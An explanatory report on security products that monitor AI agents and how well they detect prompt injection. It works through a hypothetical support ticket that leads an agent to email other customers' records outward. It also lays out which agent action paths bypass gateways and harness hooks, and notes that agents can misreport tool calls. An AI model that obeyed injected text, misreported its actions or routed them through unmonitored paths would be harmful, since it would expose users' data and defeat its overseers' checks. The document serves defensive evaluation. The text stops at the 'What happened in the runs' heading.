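# Detection and response products for AI agents (AI XDR) and the limits of detecting malicious instructions

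## AI agents, detection and response, and attacks made of text

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as functions that read files, query a database or send email. Security companies now sell products that record what people ask an agent to do, which tools it calls and what then happens on computers and networks. These products raise an alert or block the action when the activity looks harmful. Vendors call them AI detection and response (AIDR), agentic detection and response (ADR) and MCP-XDR, among other names. "AI XDR" is a convenient name for the whole group, taken from extended detection and response (XDR), an older type of product that combines security records from devices, networks, identities and cloud services to find and stop attacks.

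The hard case for AI XDR is an attack that contains no malicious code. Someone writes a few sentences, an agent reads them while working, and the agent uses tools and permissions it already has to do something its owner never wanted. The main open question about these products is how reliably they can detect such an attack. The answer depends on how an agent turns text into actions and which of those steps leave a record.

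### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, passes it text and carries out the tool calls it requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's message.
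2. The model reads the prompt and generates an output.
3. The output is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
4. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, prompt back to the model.

The cycle stops when the model replies without requesting another tool. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

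In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a shell command that prints the file, and the file's contents become part of the next prompt, so whoever wrote the README has written part of the model's input. Messages in the prompt are labeled system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority, and tool results have their own type. The labels only indicate how much weight the model should give each item, and nothing in the loop prevents a sentence in a tool result from changing the model's next output.

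The loop also makes the harness a place where a monitor could find evidence, because the harness handles nearly everything in readable form, including the user's request, each tool call and each result. The model's reasoning is a partial exception in Codex, where the harness receives a short summary of it and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

### What passes between an agent and its tools

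Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The host is the program that runs the agent, the client is the part of the host that communicates over MCP, and MCP servers are the separate programs that provide the tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company machines, cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something in the world grew from 27% to 65% of usage.

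An exchange used to begin with a handshake, in which client and server identified themselves and, over the web, could agree on a session identifier. The Model Context Protocol (2026) revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session identifier. Each request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A client can still ask what a server supports before making other requests, but it doesn't have to. The change affects monitoring slightly, because a product that grouped an agent's calls by session identifier needs another key. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes documents a convention for including trace identifiers in each request, which could serve as that key if clients adopt it.

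Next the client asks for the list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it accepts (Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools*, 2026). The harness puts these definitions in the prompt, because the model needs them to choose a tool. Whoever writes the server therefore puts text in front of the model before the agent has called any tool, and can change that text later, because the list may vary over time. A malicious description is one form of what security researchers call tool poisoning.

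When the model picks a tool, the client sends a call with the tool's name and arguments. Since July 2026, calls over the web must also include the method and the tool's name in the request headers, so that a gateway, a checkpoint through which an organisation routes its agents' traffic, can allow or refuse a call without opening the body. The headers alone would show that an agent called an email tool, but nothing of the message unless the server's author had marked an argument for copying into a header.

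The server runs the function and returns a result, usually text, which the client passes to the model. The specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, but it is hard to see what that could mean for a support ticket or a web page, where the dangerous part may be an ordinary English sentence. It also recommends that developers always let a person refuse a tool call, but the protocol does not enforce this.

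In the middle of a call, a server may also need the client to put a question to the user, generate text with the client's model, or list the folders the client exposes (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). Before July 2026, the server sent such a request while the original call stayed open. Under the current rules, the server ends the call with a result that means "input required" and names what it needs, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached (Model Context Protocol, *Multi Round-Trip Requests*). The server can include a block of its own data for the client to send back unread. The July revision discourages new use of the text-generation and folder requests, though both will keep working for at least a year. For a monitor, each of these requests is another point where text from a server can reach a person or a model.

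### From antivirus to XDR

Conventional antivirus software tried to recognise malicious files and stop them from running. Some attacks always got through, so separate tools emerged that recorded activity on a machine to help analysts find intrusions already under way. According to the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, the Gartner analyst Anton Chuvakin named these tools "Endpoint Threat Detection and Response" in 2013, and by 2015 the name had become endpoint detection and response (EDR). An EDR sensor logs which process started which other process, which files each one wrote and which network connections it opened. An analyst can respond by using EDR to kill a process or disconnect a machine from the network.

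But an intruder with a stolen password may never run anything unusual on a laptop. XDR combines endpoint records with records from other sources, so a strange login, a cloud download and a new process can appear as one incident. The range of records is still growing. Forrester (2026), a research firm that has compared XDR platforms since 2021, added identity and cloud as separate criteria in this year's comparison because attacks visible there can otherwise go unnoticed.

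An agent leaves many traces in such records. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a running agent as often being a tree of processes: the host, the MCP servers it started, and the shells and browsers that those servers drive. An EDR tool can log that whole tree, but it lacks the text that led the agent to start those processes. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the monitoring system that Uber built for its own agents, gives the example of an agent that writes a file. EDR records the write but not the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning about what to write or the MCP tools involved, so stealing a credential and saving a configuration file can look alike.

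Network records add little, because a prompt travels to the model's provider inside an ordinary encrypted web request. Correlating sources doesn't help either if none of them contains the reason for an action. CyberDefenders' *What Is AI Detection and Response (AIDR)?*, a guide from a security training company, gives the example of an agent that reads a customer database. XDR can log the access but cannot distinguish an assigned task from one that came from a poisoned document. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to AIDR* describes the same limits of EDR and XDR. CrowdStrike sells both, but it also sells the proposed remedy, so its account alone would be weak evidence. Uber's account is stronger evidence, because the company was writing about tools that had not met its own needs.

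A monitor can still get the text. Uber's sensor collects it from the databases and log files that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep on the user's machine, and an endpoint product could gather the same files. It is harder to decide whether anything in the text is an attack.

### Prompt injection and instruction-level attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the wishes of its user or operator. It is direct when the attacker types it into the model's input, and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or an email. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to place text where the agent will read it. CyberDefenders attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Databases had a similar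 flaw, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately, but prompts have no equally firm separation.

Some injections are only the first stage of a conventional attack. Text might cause a coding agent to download and run a malicious program, which gives an EDR sensor a file and a process to examine. An instruction-level attack works through the meaning of text and contains no malicious code, so a scanner has nothing to match.

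Some authors call the level at which such attacks work the "logic layer". The term can mislead because its best-known use is narrower. *Logic-Layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Huang, Atta and Mehmood, 2026) applies it to instructions that an attacker plants in an agent's memory or document store to take effect later, when some condition is met. Instruction-level attacks also include sentences that work as soon as the agent reads them, without memory or a trigger.

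### A support agent and one bad ticket

Suppose a company runs an agent that answers customer support tickets, with tools to read tickets, query the customer database and send email. A ticket arrives about a late refund. Further down, in the same polite tone, the writer says that an account review is in progress and asks support to send the contact details and order histories of several other customers to an outside address.

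The agent's standing instruction is to resolve open tickets. When it reads this one, the ticket's full text enters the prompt. If the model treats the request as part of resolving the ticket, it outputs a database query. The harness runs the query and appends the records to the prompt. The model then outputs a call to the email tool, with the records in the body and the outside address as the recipient.

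| Action | Why the agent has permission | What ordinary security logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Answering tickets is its job | The agent's account opened a new ticket |
| Query the customer database | It needs orders and contact details to answer questions | An authorised account ran a valid query |
| Send the email | It writes to customers, who are all outside the company | The support address sent a message to an external recipient |

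This sequence involves no malware, stolen password or unusual process. Removing any one of the permissions would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from doing its work. A query for ten thousand customers might stand out by its size, but an attacker can avoid that by asking for five.

Li and colleagues also use a ticket example, in which a user asks for a summary of a ticket and the agent goes on to read the machine's login keys and contact a web address. Anyone who compares the request with the actions can tell that something is wrong, because summarising a ticket never requires login keys. The support agent's actions, by contrast, are routine. A business customer might open a ticket asking for its own order history to be sent to its accountant. The agent would make the same three calls in the same order, and the email would again go to a stranger. This request differs from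 the attack in whose records are sent and whether the person asking has a right to them, and the ticket's wording may not establish either point.

Practitioners call the combination behind this example the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. A March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that MCP contributors have proposed labels that would mark a tool as handling sensitive data or as able to send data outside. Such labels could help a monitor notice when an agent has all three, but many useful agents do, including the one in this example. The labels also come from the server's author, and the specification requires clients to distrust labels from servers they don't trust.

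### What vendors call these products

The use of the term "detection and response" for AI security products predates AI agents. In July 2022 the start-up HiddenLayer launched "Machine Learning Detection & Response", a product to protect machine-learning systems from attack, according to DEVOPSdigest's *HiddenLayer Emerges from Stealth* (2022). By March 2024 the company had stopped using that name for its platform, and HiddenLayer (2024) announced "AI Detection & Response for Generative AI", which intercepts traffic to and from applications built on language models.

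On 20 June 2025 Xeris (2025), a start-up with offices in Tel Aviv, announced what it called the first MCP-XDR, named after the protocol that connects AI agents to tools. It was an addition to the MCP gateway Xeris had released six weeks earlier. The name was new, but HiddenLayer was already selling detection and response for AI, though Xeris aimed its product specifically at MCP servers.

AIDR has since become the most common term. CrowdStrike acquired the term when it bought the company Pangea. In *AI detection and response emerges as a security category*, Villamil (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, describing AIDR as more a category than a product, and one that includes gateways, prompt security, model security and harnesses. ADR is a newer term, which Li and colleagues used in May 2026 for Uber's in-house system. In October, the security company SentinelOne launched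 Singularity Agentic Detection and Response (Help Net Security, 2026, *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents*). A buyer can't infer much from the initials, because a product sold as AIDR may monitor employees' use of chatbots, a company's own agents, or both.

AIDR can also be confused with security products that use AI to help analysts. CyberDefenders explains that AIDR protects AI systems, while "AI-powered" XDR uses AI to protect everything else. Help Net Security's *CyberProof Agentic MXDR Service brings AI agents to managed detection and response* (2026) describes a clear example of the second kind, a service whose agents sort alerts and, according to the company, handle up to two-thirds of investigations without a person. Although its name contains both "agentic" and "XDR", its purpose is to do analysts' work, not to monitor a customer's AI agents. Some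 products do both. SentinelOne's, for example, monitors a customer's agents and also has an AI feature that investigates the alerts.

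## What vendors say their products monitor and do

In the autumn of 2026, four security companies released products that monitor agents: CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR One, SentinelOne's Singularity ADR and Sysdig's AI Defense. Microsoft has added similar functions to Defender, its family of security products. All five find the agents, collect records of what the agents do, join those records into a chain, check the chain for signs of an attack, and respond, in roughly that order.

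Most public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them. It is decent evidence about design, since any customer can check the documented inspection points and the agents they work with, but poor evidence about how many attacks a product catches. The launch announcements don't include a set of realistic attacks or a count of the ones the product missed, and a customer would need both to check how well it detects attacks.

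### Finding the agents

The products first list a company's agents, because the company can't set rules for agents it doesn't know about. CrowdStrike's press release (2026) describes a live list of running and dormant agents on company computers, with the person who deployed each one. SentinelOne's list also includes MCP servers and "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. According to Help Net Security, it shows each item's permissions and the employee responsible. Sysdig builds its list from live activity because, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, an agent can pick up a new skill or connection halfway through a job, so a list may be wrong within hours.

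Palo Alto Networks acquired part of its technology through a deal for Koi, a start-up focused on the plugins, packages, scripts and model files that change how a computer behaves without central oversight (Help Net Security, *Palo Alto Networks intends to acquire Koi, advancing agentic endpoint security*, 2026). Cortex XDR One still reflects that focus. *Cortex XDR One Takes On Cisco AI Defense* (Mills, 2026) describes scans of AI models and software packages before deployment, and a waiting period before new versions are installed. These checks could catch a malicious plugin, but they don't apply to malicious instructions in a support ticket, because tickets aren't installed.

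A product can often find many more kinds of agent than it can inspect. In October 2026 Microsoft said it could discover 60 kinds of agent running on users' machines, up from 25, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026). But Microsoft's documentation for inspecting agents' prompts and tool calls lists only two, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. In a blog post, Microsoft promised support for two more, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex.

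The company built the support agent described earlier, so it would hardly need an inventory to know that the agent exists. The list of permissions could still be useful, because it would show before any attack that the agent has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta".

### Where the records come from

No single collection point supplies both an agent's text and its effects on a computer, so the products combine several.

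The oldest monitoring method is the sensor that EDR products already install, which CrowdStrike reuses for agents. Sysdig's sensor, developed from the open-source monitoring tool Falco, works at the level of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sysdig's chief technology officer, Loris Degioanni, argues that an agent's account of its actions is useful context but not evidence, because an agent can misreport a tool call but can't rewrite its interactions with the system. On this view, any mismatch between the agent's log and the kernel record counts as a detection.

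Sysdig reports that the kernel records about seven processes for each action in an agent's log. The announcement doesn't specify the sample or the agents involved. The ratio supports the view that an agent's log is a summary. It doesn't mean that agents conceal six out of seven actions, because a single shell command often starts several helper programs.

The text comes from hooks, which are points in the agent's cycle where the harness pauses and passes data to an outside program. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender scans the text at three hooks: when the user submits a prompt, before a tool call runs, and after the tool returns its response. It does not monitor the agent's process continuously. pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* explains that without hooks, Defender can still observe what the agent later does on the machine, but with less context. Hooks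 exist only where the agent's developer has provided them, which is one reason the lists of supported agents are short. CrowdStrike's product page for Falcon Guardian names Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor.

A gateway can collect text from agents that have no hooks, as long as their traffic passes through it. In its launch post, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a gateway that covers traffic to models and MCP servers. Palo Alto Networks sells its gateway as part of a separate product line, Prisma AIRS. The gateway was in limited preview in March 2026, according to Palo Alto Networks (2026). A banner on the company's home page, Palo Alto Networks' *Leader in Cybersecurity Protection & Software for the Modern Enterprises*, now advertises a Prisma AIRS gateway as generally available. CrowdStrike also inspects AI traffic on the user's machine. To read a prompt there, it would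 have to get the text before encryption or after decryption, and the product page doesn't explain how.

Many support agents run on a provider's platform rather than an employee's computer, so the monitor has to connect to that platform. SentinelOne lists connections to Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio, OpenAI's ChatGPT workspace agents and Anthropic's managed Claude agents. CrowdStrike had already extended the predecessor of Falcon Guardian to Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft, when a user sends a prompt to a Copilot Studio agent, the agent plans which tools to use, and Copilot Studio sends that plan to the outside monitor before the agent acts. The monitor receives only the data the platform's owner has decided to send, which for Copilot Studio includes the user's prompt, the chat history, details of the tools and the values the agent intends to pass to them.

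Vendors disagree about which collection point matters most. CrowdStrike says in a press release that the endpoint (the user's machine) is the only enforcement point with complete visibility of execution. Sysdig objects that endpoint tools record processes but not the agent's intent, and that network tools miss actions that never cross the network. Each company argues for the collection point where it already had a sensor. CrowdStrike also plans a gateway and cloud coverage, which suggests that the endpoint alone is not enough.

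### Joining a prompt to a process

The next step is meant to supply the reason for an action, which ordinary XDR lacks. SentinelOne merges agent records with EDR records in one graph. For a given process, an analyst can look up the user's request, the AI assistant that received it, the MCP server that supplied the tool, and the file or process that followed. CrowdStrike builds a similar structure called Agent Graph. Palo Alto Networks groups an agent's actions into audit trails by session, according to Frontier's *Palo Alto Networks Unveils Cortex XDR One* (2026). Sysdig's version also shows what the agent could have reached at each step and whose authority it was using.

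The announcements don't explain how the products match a tool call to the process it started. On one machine this should be fairly easy, because the harness is an ancestor of any shell it opens and the operating system records that ancestry. If the tool runs on someone else's server, there is no local process to match, so the product can probably trace the call only as far as the outgoing request unless the server's owner also supplies records.

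Marketing language also makes it unclear how much activity the products can trace. CrowdStrike promises "complete visibility" in its press release, but according to its launch post, published the same day, the product links prompts to system activity only for "supported agents".

CrowdStrike says that agents generate orders of magnitude more telemetry than human users or traditional applications. It stores these records in its own SIEM (security information and event management), a system for keeping and searching security logs. In its press release, CrowdStrike also wrongly claims that competing AI tools have no SIEM. At least one large competitor, Microsoft, sells a SIEM called Sentinel, and *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a preview that brings the full range of SIEM functions into Microsoft Defender.

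### Rules, detectors and behavior

The vendors describe three methods for picking out the bad records in a chain, and most products use more than one.

Policy rules are the simplest approach. An administrator lists the agents that may run, and Falcon Guardian blocks the rest. SentinelOne can require approval for high-risk tools. Sysdig provides templates, including rules based on the list of leading risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Some of Sysdig's checks also depend on what a credential can access, so they treat reading the key that administers production as an incident but reading a key to a test system as noise. Policy rules are predictable, but someone has to write them in advance.

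Detectors examine the text itself. Defender scans prompts, tool calls and tool responses for injected instructions. CrowdStrike uses its own SafeMind models, and the security company Lasso uses a language model as a judge. Palo Alto Networks runs small language models on its endpoint sensor, but Frontier describes their task as finding malicious or obfuscated scripts, so they don't address attacks written in plain English.

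Lasso's *AI Detection & Response* describes a product that learns a behavioral baseline for each agent and user and flags deviations. SentinelOne's "intent drift detection" compares what the user asked for with what the agent did. The two methods can give different results when a user asks an agent to do something for the first time, because the action deviates from the agent's baseline but matches the request. CrowdStrike's product page still lists behavioral baselines as "coming soon".

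In October, Microsoft announced a risk score for each agent that combines these methods. Mynavi News reports the company's example, in which an agent that handles expense claims reads a document with a hidden instruction and tries to do something unrelated to expenses, and the system flags the attempt. This is an easy case because the attacker asked for something outside the agent's job. An attacker who asked the agent to approve a false claim would be harder to catch.

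Microsoft also proposes that other AI agents, called Guardian Agents, do much of the monitoring. People would set the policies and approval conditions, and the Guardian Agents would investigate changes in risk and recommend or carry out a response. Microsoft argues that no security team can read every alert from thousands of agents, which seems right. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* quotes a much stronger promise, that these agents will "watch and moderate every action of every agent, before it happens, 24/7". According to the article, Project Perception, the system they belong to, is still not widely available.

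### What a product can do about it

The mildest response is an alert. In audit mode, Microsoft Defender records a suspected injection and raises an alert but lets the action go ahead. Microsoft recommends starting in this mode to check accuracy before switching to blocking, and Sysdig's policies also only raise alerts at first. A company may therefore run one of these products for some time before the product blocks anything.

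A hold pauses the action until a person approves it, while a block refuses it. Microsoft says that for agents built in Copilot Studio, Defender blocks the tool call before it runs, the user gets a notice, and an alert appears beside the customer's other security incidents. In an article on attack scenarios, Microsoft (2026) argues for checking each call while the agent runs, because checks made when a developer builds an agent can't cover everything the agent will later read.

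Stronger responses act on the whole agent. SentinelOne says it can stop one agent mid-action while the rest of a workflow continues. Sysdig kills the process if a forbidden action gets past the block. CrowdStrike's "kill switch" cuts off access to a chosen AI model or provider at the gateway. Using it to stop one misbehaving agent may also disrupt others that depend on the same provider. CrowdStrike lists a version that works by type of agent as "coming soon."

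The launch announcements for the four new products don't list revoking credentials as a response to a hijacked agent, though it would be a natural one because it works wherever the agent is running. Microsoft comes closest, with a planned system that changes an agent's permissions as its risk changes. For example, the system could let an agent keep reading data but stop it from writing any. A related feature removes permissions when a task ends.

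When an attack sends data out, the timing of the response matters more than its severity. Killing a process after it has written a bad file may still allow a cleanup, but killing the support agent after it has emailed out customers' records doesn't protect those customers.

### The products side by side

The entries below rely on CrowdStrike's pages and SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026); Frontier and Mills for Palo Alto Networks; Help Net Security for SentinelOne and Sysdig; and Microsoft's documentation.

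| Product | Where it collects | What it records | What it can stop | Available or announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian | Endpoint sensor, network inspection on the machine, hooks in coding agents, gateway | Prompts, identities, skills, tool calls, MCP servers and the system activity that follows | Unapproved agents, detected injections, exposure of sensitive data, access to a model provider | Launched 1 September 2026 with the gateway in pre-beta and due the next quarter |
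| Palo Alto Cortex XDR One | One endpoint sensor for agents and ordinary XDR | Inventory with risk scores, agent sessions, endpoint activity | Actions that break policy, such as destructive shell commands; malicious scripts | Announced 19 October 2026 without a precise date for general availability |
| SentinelOne Singularity ADR | Endpoints, cloud workloads, MCP gateway, four outside agent platforms | User request, assistant, MCP server, resulting file or process | Detected injections, tool poisoning and credential theft; a single agent in mid-action | Announced October 2026; the announcement marks no feature as still to come |
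| Sysdig AI Defense | Kernel sensor, harness, managed agent platforms | Tool calls with arguments and targets, processes, reach of credentials, policy decisions | Unvetted MCP servers and skills, risky credential reads, whole processes | Generally available, November 2026 |
| Microsoft Defender | Hooks in two coding agents; planned tool calls from Copilot Studio | Prompts, tool calls, tool responses | Tool calls and prompts that it classifies as suspicious | Documentation labels local-agent protection a preview; Microsoft announced an extension on Windows in November 2026 |

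SiliconANGLE reports that Falcon Guardian's predecessor became generally available in December 2025 and gained endpoint protection in March 2026. Sysdig also announced a forerunner to its product that March, a set of detections for coding agents (Sysdig, 2026).

CrowdStrike's documents are inconsistent about which operating systems Falcon Guardian covers. The launch post says that it discovers agents on Windows, macOS and Linux, but the press release from the same day mentions only Windows and macOS, and the later product page lists Linux as "coming soon". A customer with Linux machines would want to see Linux support demonstrated.

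### The support ticket as a record

The table below shows what such a record would contain for the support agent and its bad ticket. It assumes that the agent's platform passes the monitor the request, each tool call with its arguments, and each result. The left-hand column lists the fields that a product with all the features above could fill in. The other columns compare the attack with the business customer's harmless request about its accountant.

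| Field | Malicious ticket | Accountant's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and responsible employee | Support agent, head of support | The same |
| Standing request | Resolve open tickets | The same |
| First tool call | Read the ticket | The same |
| Tool response | Complaint about a refund, then a polite request to send five other customers' records to an outside address | Polite request to send the writer's own order history to an outside address |
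| Second tool call, with arguments | Database query with five customer numbers, none of them the writer's | Database query with the writer's customer number |
| Third tool call, with arguments | Email to the outside address with the records in the body | The same, with one customer's records |
| Local processes | Few or none, because the tools run on remote servers | The same |

The record contains far more than the three lines in an ordinary security log. It includes the ticket's wording and the customer numbers, either of which could expose the attack. The last row shows that a kernel sensor adds almost nothing in this case, though it can be useful with coding agents.

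The monitor can intervene at three points. The first is when the first tool call returns the ticket's text, which a detector could flag. Microsoft describes a similar case, in which a hidden prompt causes a human-resources chatbot to send out confidential salaries, and says without qualification that Defender will detect and block this. Its post gives a known injection pattern as an example of suspicious content. The ticket contains no recognizable pattern of this kind, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, and its request has the same form as the accountant's.

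The query is better evidence. A rule that lets the agent look up only the customer who wrote the ticket would stop the attack and allow the accountant's request. But a vendor can't ship this rule as a template, because it depends on how a particular company's tickets relate to its customer numbers. The rule also assumes the company knows who wrote the ticket. If the attacker has taken over a real customer's account, the rule still protects other customers' records but not that customer's.

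The last chance to stop the email is to hold it for approval. A reviewer would probably refuse if told that five customers' records are about to go to a stranger, but might not if shown only a recipient and a block of text for the fortieth time that morning. Requiring approval for every outgoing email would also remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

The behavioral checks do worse. All three tool calls are routine for this agent, so SentinelOne's comparison of request and action would find little drift, and a learned baseline wouldn't help much either. Sysdig's test compares what an agent reports with what it does, and it would find no mismatch because the agent has reported everything accurately.

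The log of the agent's activity is still useful if every check fails. Once a customer complains, an analyst can find the ticket, see whose records leaked and search for other tickets with the same address. Microsoft supports such searches for Copilot Studio agents by collecting their audit logs and letting analysts write their own queries. The products are therefore easier to justify as investigation tools than as detectors, because investigation requires only that the log entries exist and are linked correctly.

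### The published numbers

Lasso is one of the few vendors that publish a figure for how well their products detect attacks. Its product page gives a "threat detection accuracy rate" of 98.6% and elsewhere gives the same number for new attacks that get past rules and signatures. These are different claims, and it would be surprising if a detector did exactly as well on new attacks as on threats in general. Lasso doesn't say on the page what data the test used, how many attacks it included, who ran it, or whether it scored prompts, actions or whole sessions.

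Even with those details, accuracy would be a poor measure for this job. Accuracy is the share of all items, harmful and harmless, that a detector classifies correctly:

accuracy = (attacks flagged + harmless items passed) / all items

Attacks are rare in most companies. If fewer than 1.4% of items are attacks, a product that never flags anything is more than 98.6% accurate.

A more generous reading is that Lasso's product catches 98.6% of attacks and also passes 98.6% of harmless items. If a company's agents perform 100,000 actions a day and ten are malicious, the product would catch nearly all ten. It would also flag 1.4% of the 99,990 harmless actions, which is about 1,400 false alarms, or 140 for every real attack. Blocking all of those actions would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, and reviewing them would keep several analysts busy. The same figure could therefore describe a product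 that catches nothing or one that catches almost everything but raises many false alarms, so a buyer needs the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately.

Lasso promises enforcement with "zero latency", but the same page lists a time to block of under 50 milliseconds and a time to detect of under 200. These claims could all be true if the times are measured from different starting points, but the page doesn't define the measurements. A delay of 50 milliseconds would hardly matter to an agent that spends several seconds on each step.

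Palo Alto Networks claims that Cortex XDR One reduces false positives by up to 95%. Mills reports that the figure comes from the company's own benchmarks and that nobody has published an independent validation. It is a best case, and Mills doesn't say how many false positives there were before the reduction. A cut from 1,000 a day to 50 would save analysts far more work than a cut from 20 to one. It is also unclear whether the false positives concerned agents or the ordinary endpoint activity that the product also monitors.

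A fall in false positives does not show how many attacks a detector misses. The easiest way to get fewer false alarms from any detector is to make it less sensitive, which also lowers the detection rate. Palo Alto Networks may well have improved its detector, but a higher threshold could also explain the 95% figure.

CrowdStrike gives no detection rate for Falcon Guardian in its launch documents. Three customers quoted on the product's page praise its visibility, data protection and control over how staff use AI, but none mentions an attack that it caught. CrowdStrike also sells a service in which human analysts look for agent manipulation that it says "automated detections may miss".

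### Tests by outsiders

Buyers of ordinary security software can consult outside tests. The research organization MITRE tests products against the known techniques of real intruders, and the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives measures how often products prevent attacks. *Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR vs SentinelOne Singularity XDR*, a page in the product directory CyberSecTools, lists 100% detection in MITRE evaluations for both products and 99% prevention in an AV-Comparatives test for Cortex XDR.

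These scores are for the older products, so they can't be assumed to apply to the agent features that share their names and sensors. They measure how well a product detects an intruder's programs and techniques on a machine. The bad support ticket involves neither, so a product could score perfectly and still let every such ticket through.

Public results for the agent features are much more limited. Cortex XDR One lacks validation, and Mills notes that no independent benchmark is publicly available for the accuracy of the firewall in Cisco's competing product, AI Defense. That firewall inspects prompts before they reach a model.

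A useful test is possible, but it would be harder to run than a malware test. The tester would give the same agent the same jobs with and without injected instructions, and with the product on and off. The runs without the product would show which injections the model refuses on its own, so that the vendor doesn't get credit for those. The tester would then count the attacks that succeeded and the legitimate jobs that the product interrupted. Some of the harmless jobs would need to look suspicious, like the accountant's request, because a product can look very accurate when it is tested only on obviously harmless ones.

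## Which agent actions a monitor can see

Counting the attacks a product missed doesn't explain why it missed them. The product may have examined the harmful step and judged it acceptable, or the agent may have taken the step through a route the product doesn't monitor. Researchers can look for unmonitored routes without staging attacks by having an agent perform a fixed set of actions and counting how many the product evaluated.

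In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) used software of the same name to study which agent actions a control can check. They listed the routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, worked out which routes a control could check from each place a company might install it, and tested some of the routes on real controls. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened on the machine, so the results don't depend on a control's own reports of its coverage.

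### Fifteen paths and eight placements

An agent can affect the world without a visible call to a tool server. For example, the harness can write a file itself, or a program the agent started can keep running after the tool call ends. Toyoda and colleagues count 15 such paths in nine families.

The comparison covers eight placements. The first is a bare harness with no control. Three use a gateway and differ in what else the company blocks or routes through it. The other four are the harness's own permission system, that system combined with a gateway, a policy engine inside the agent's process, and the operating-system kernel.

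An action counts as *checked* if it passes a point where the control makes a decision about it, even if the control approves everything it receives. It counts as *bypassed* if it takes effect without passing such a point, and as *prevented* if something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. Some outcomes are conditional because they depend on how a company has connected its systems.

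The table gives the outcomes that the researchers derived for three of the placements.

| Family of paths | Basic gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work inside the harness: tools that only change memory; direct operations on files or the network | Neither | Memory-only tools | Direct operations |
| Started programs: those that finish with the tool call; those that outlive it | Neither | Those that finish with the call | Both |
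| Network connections: direct ones; ones through a helper program on the same machine | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Calls to tool servers over HTTP, the web's protocol | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Calls to local tool servers, by two kinds of channel | Neither | Both | Both |
| Tools that themselves call a tool server | Conditional | Bypassed | Checked |
| Delegation to another agent | Conditional | Conditional | Checked |
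| Work left for a scheduler or background service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Conditional |
| Other channels: effects drawn from model output without a tool call; protocol messages other than tool calls; requests from a tool server to the harness | Protocol messages, conditionally | None | All three |

A basic gateway therefore checks one of the 15 paths. If the company also blocks direct outgoing connections, it prevents the use of one more. If it routes local tool servers through the gateway, the number of paths checked rises to three. The harness's permission system and a policy engine inside the agent's process each check five. A control in the kernel could check 13 unconditionally.

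No monitor outside the kernel can see these five kinds of activity: operations the harness performs directly, connections made through a local helper program, scheduled work, programs that keep running after their tool call ends, and requests from a tool server to the harness.

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files as examples of direct operations. But a tool call triggers those tools, so a monitor at the hook that Claude Code runs before each tool call should at least receive the request, even though it wouldn't observe the file operation. Under the current MCP rules, tool servers send their requests inside the result of a tool call, so a gateway that inspects results could read them.

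The counts aren't weighted by frequency or danger either. An agent might make thousands of tool calls for every job it schedules, so five paths out of 15 could be a tiny share of its activity. But an attacker can choose an unmonitored path even if agents rarely use it. The researchers drew up the list in discussion with two AI models, and another team could reasonably divide the paths differently.

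### Why adding controls leaves the same gaps

According to the researchers' derivation, a gateway in front of an agent combined with the harness's hooks checks the same five paths as the harness's permission system alone. The gateway and the hooks both examine tool calls on their way from the model to a tool, so neither records an action that isn't a tool call.

The second control does add detail. The harness records the session in which the model made the request, and the gateway records the message that was actually sent. If the two records of a call disagree, an analyst can investigate the discrepancy.

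Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls adds information but no coverage. That is true of the five gaps but too strong as a general rule. A company that paired the harness's permissions with the strictest gateway setup would check five paths, block direct network connections and perhaps cover some of the four conditional paths. The paper's table also marks tools that call other tools as bypassing the combined design, but as conditional for the gateway alone. The combination may therefore cover slightly more than the table shows.

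Pairing the harness with the kernel is more promising. On paper, the two together check every path except scheduled work, which stays conditional.

### What happened in the runs

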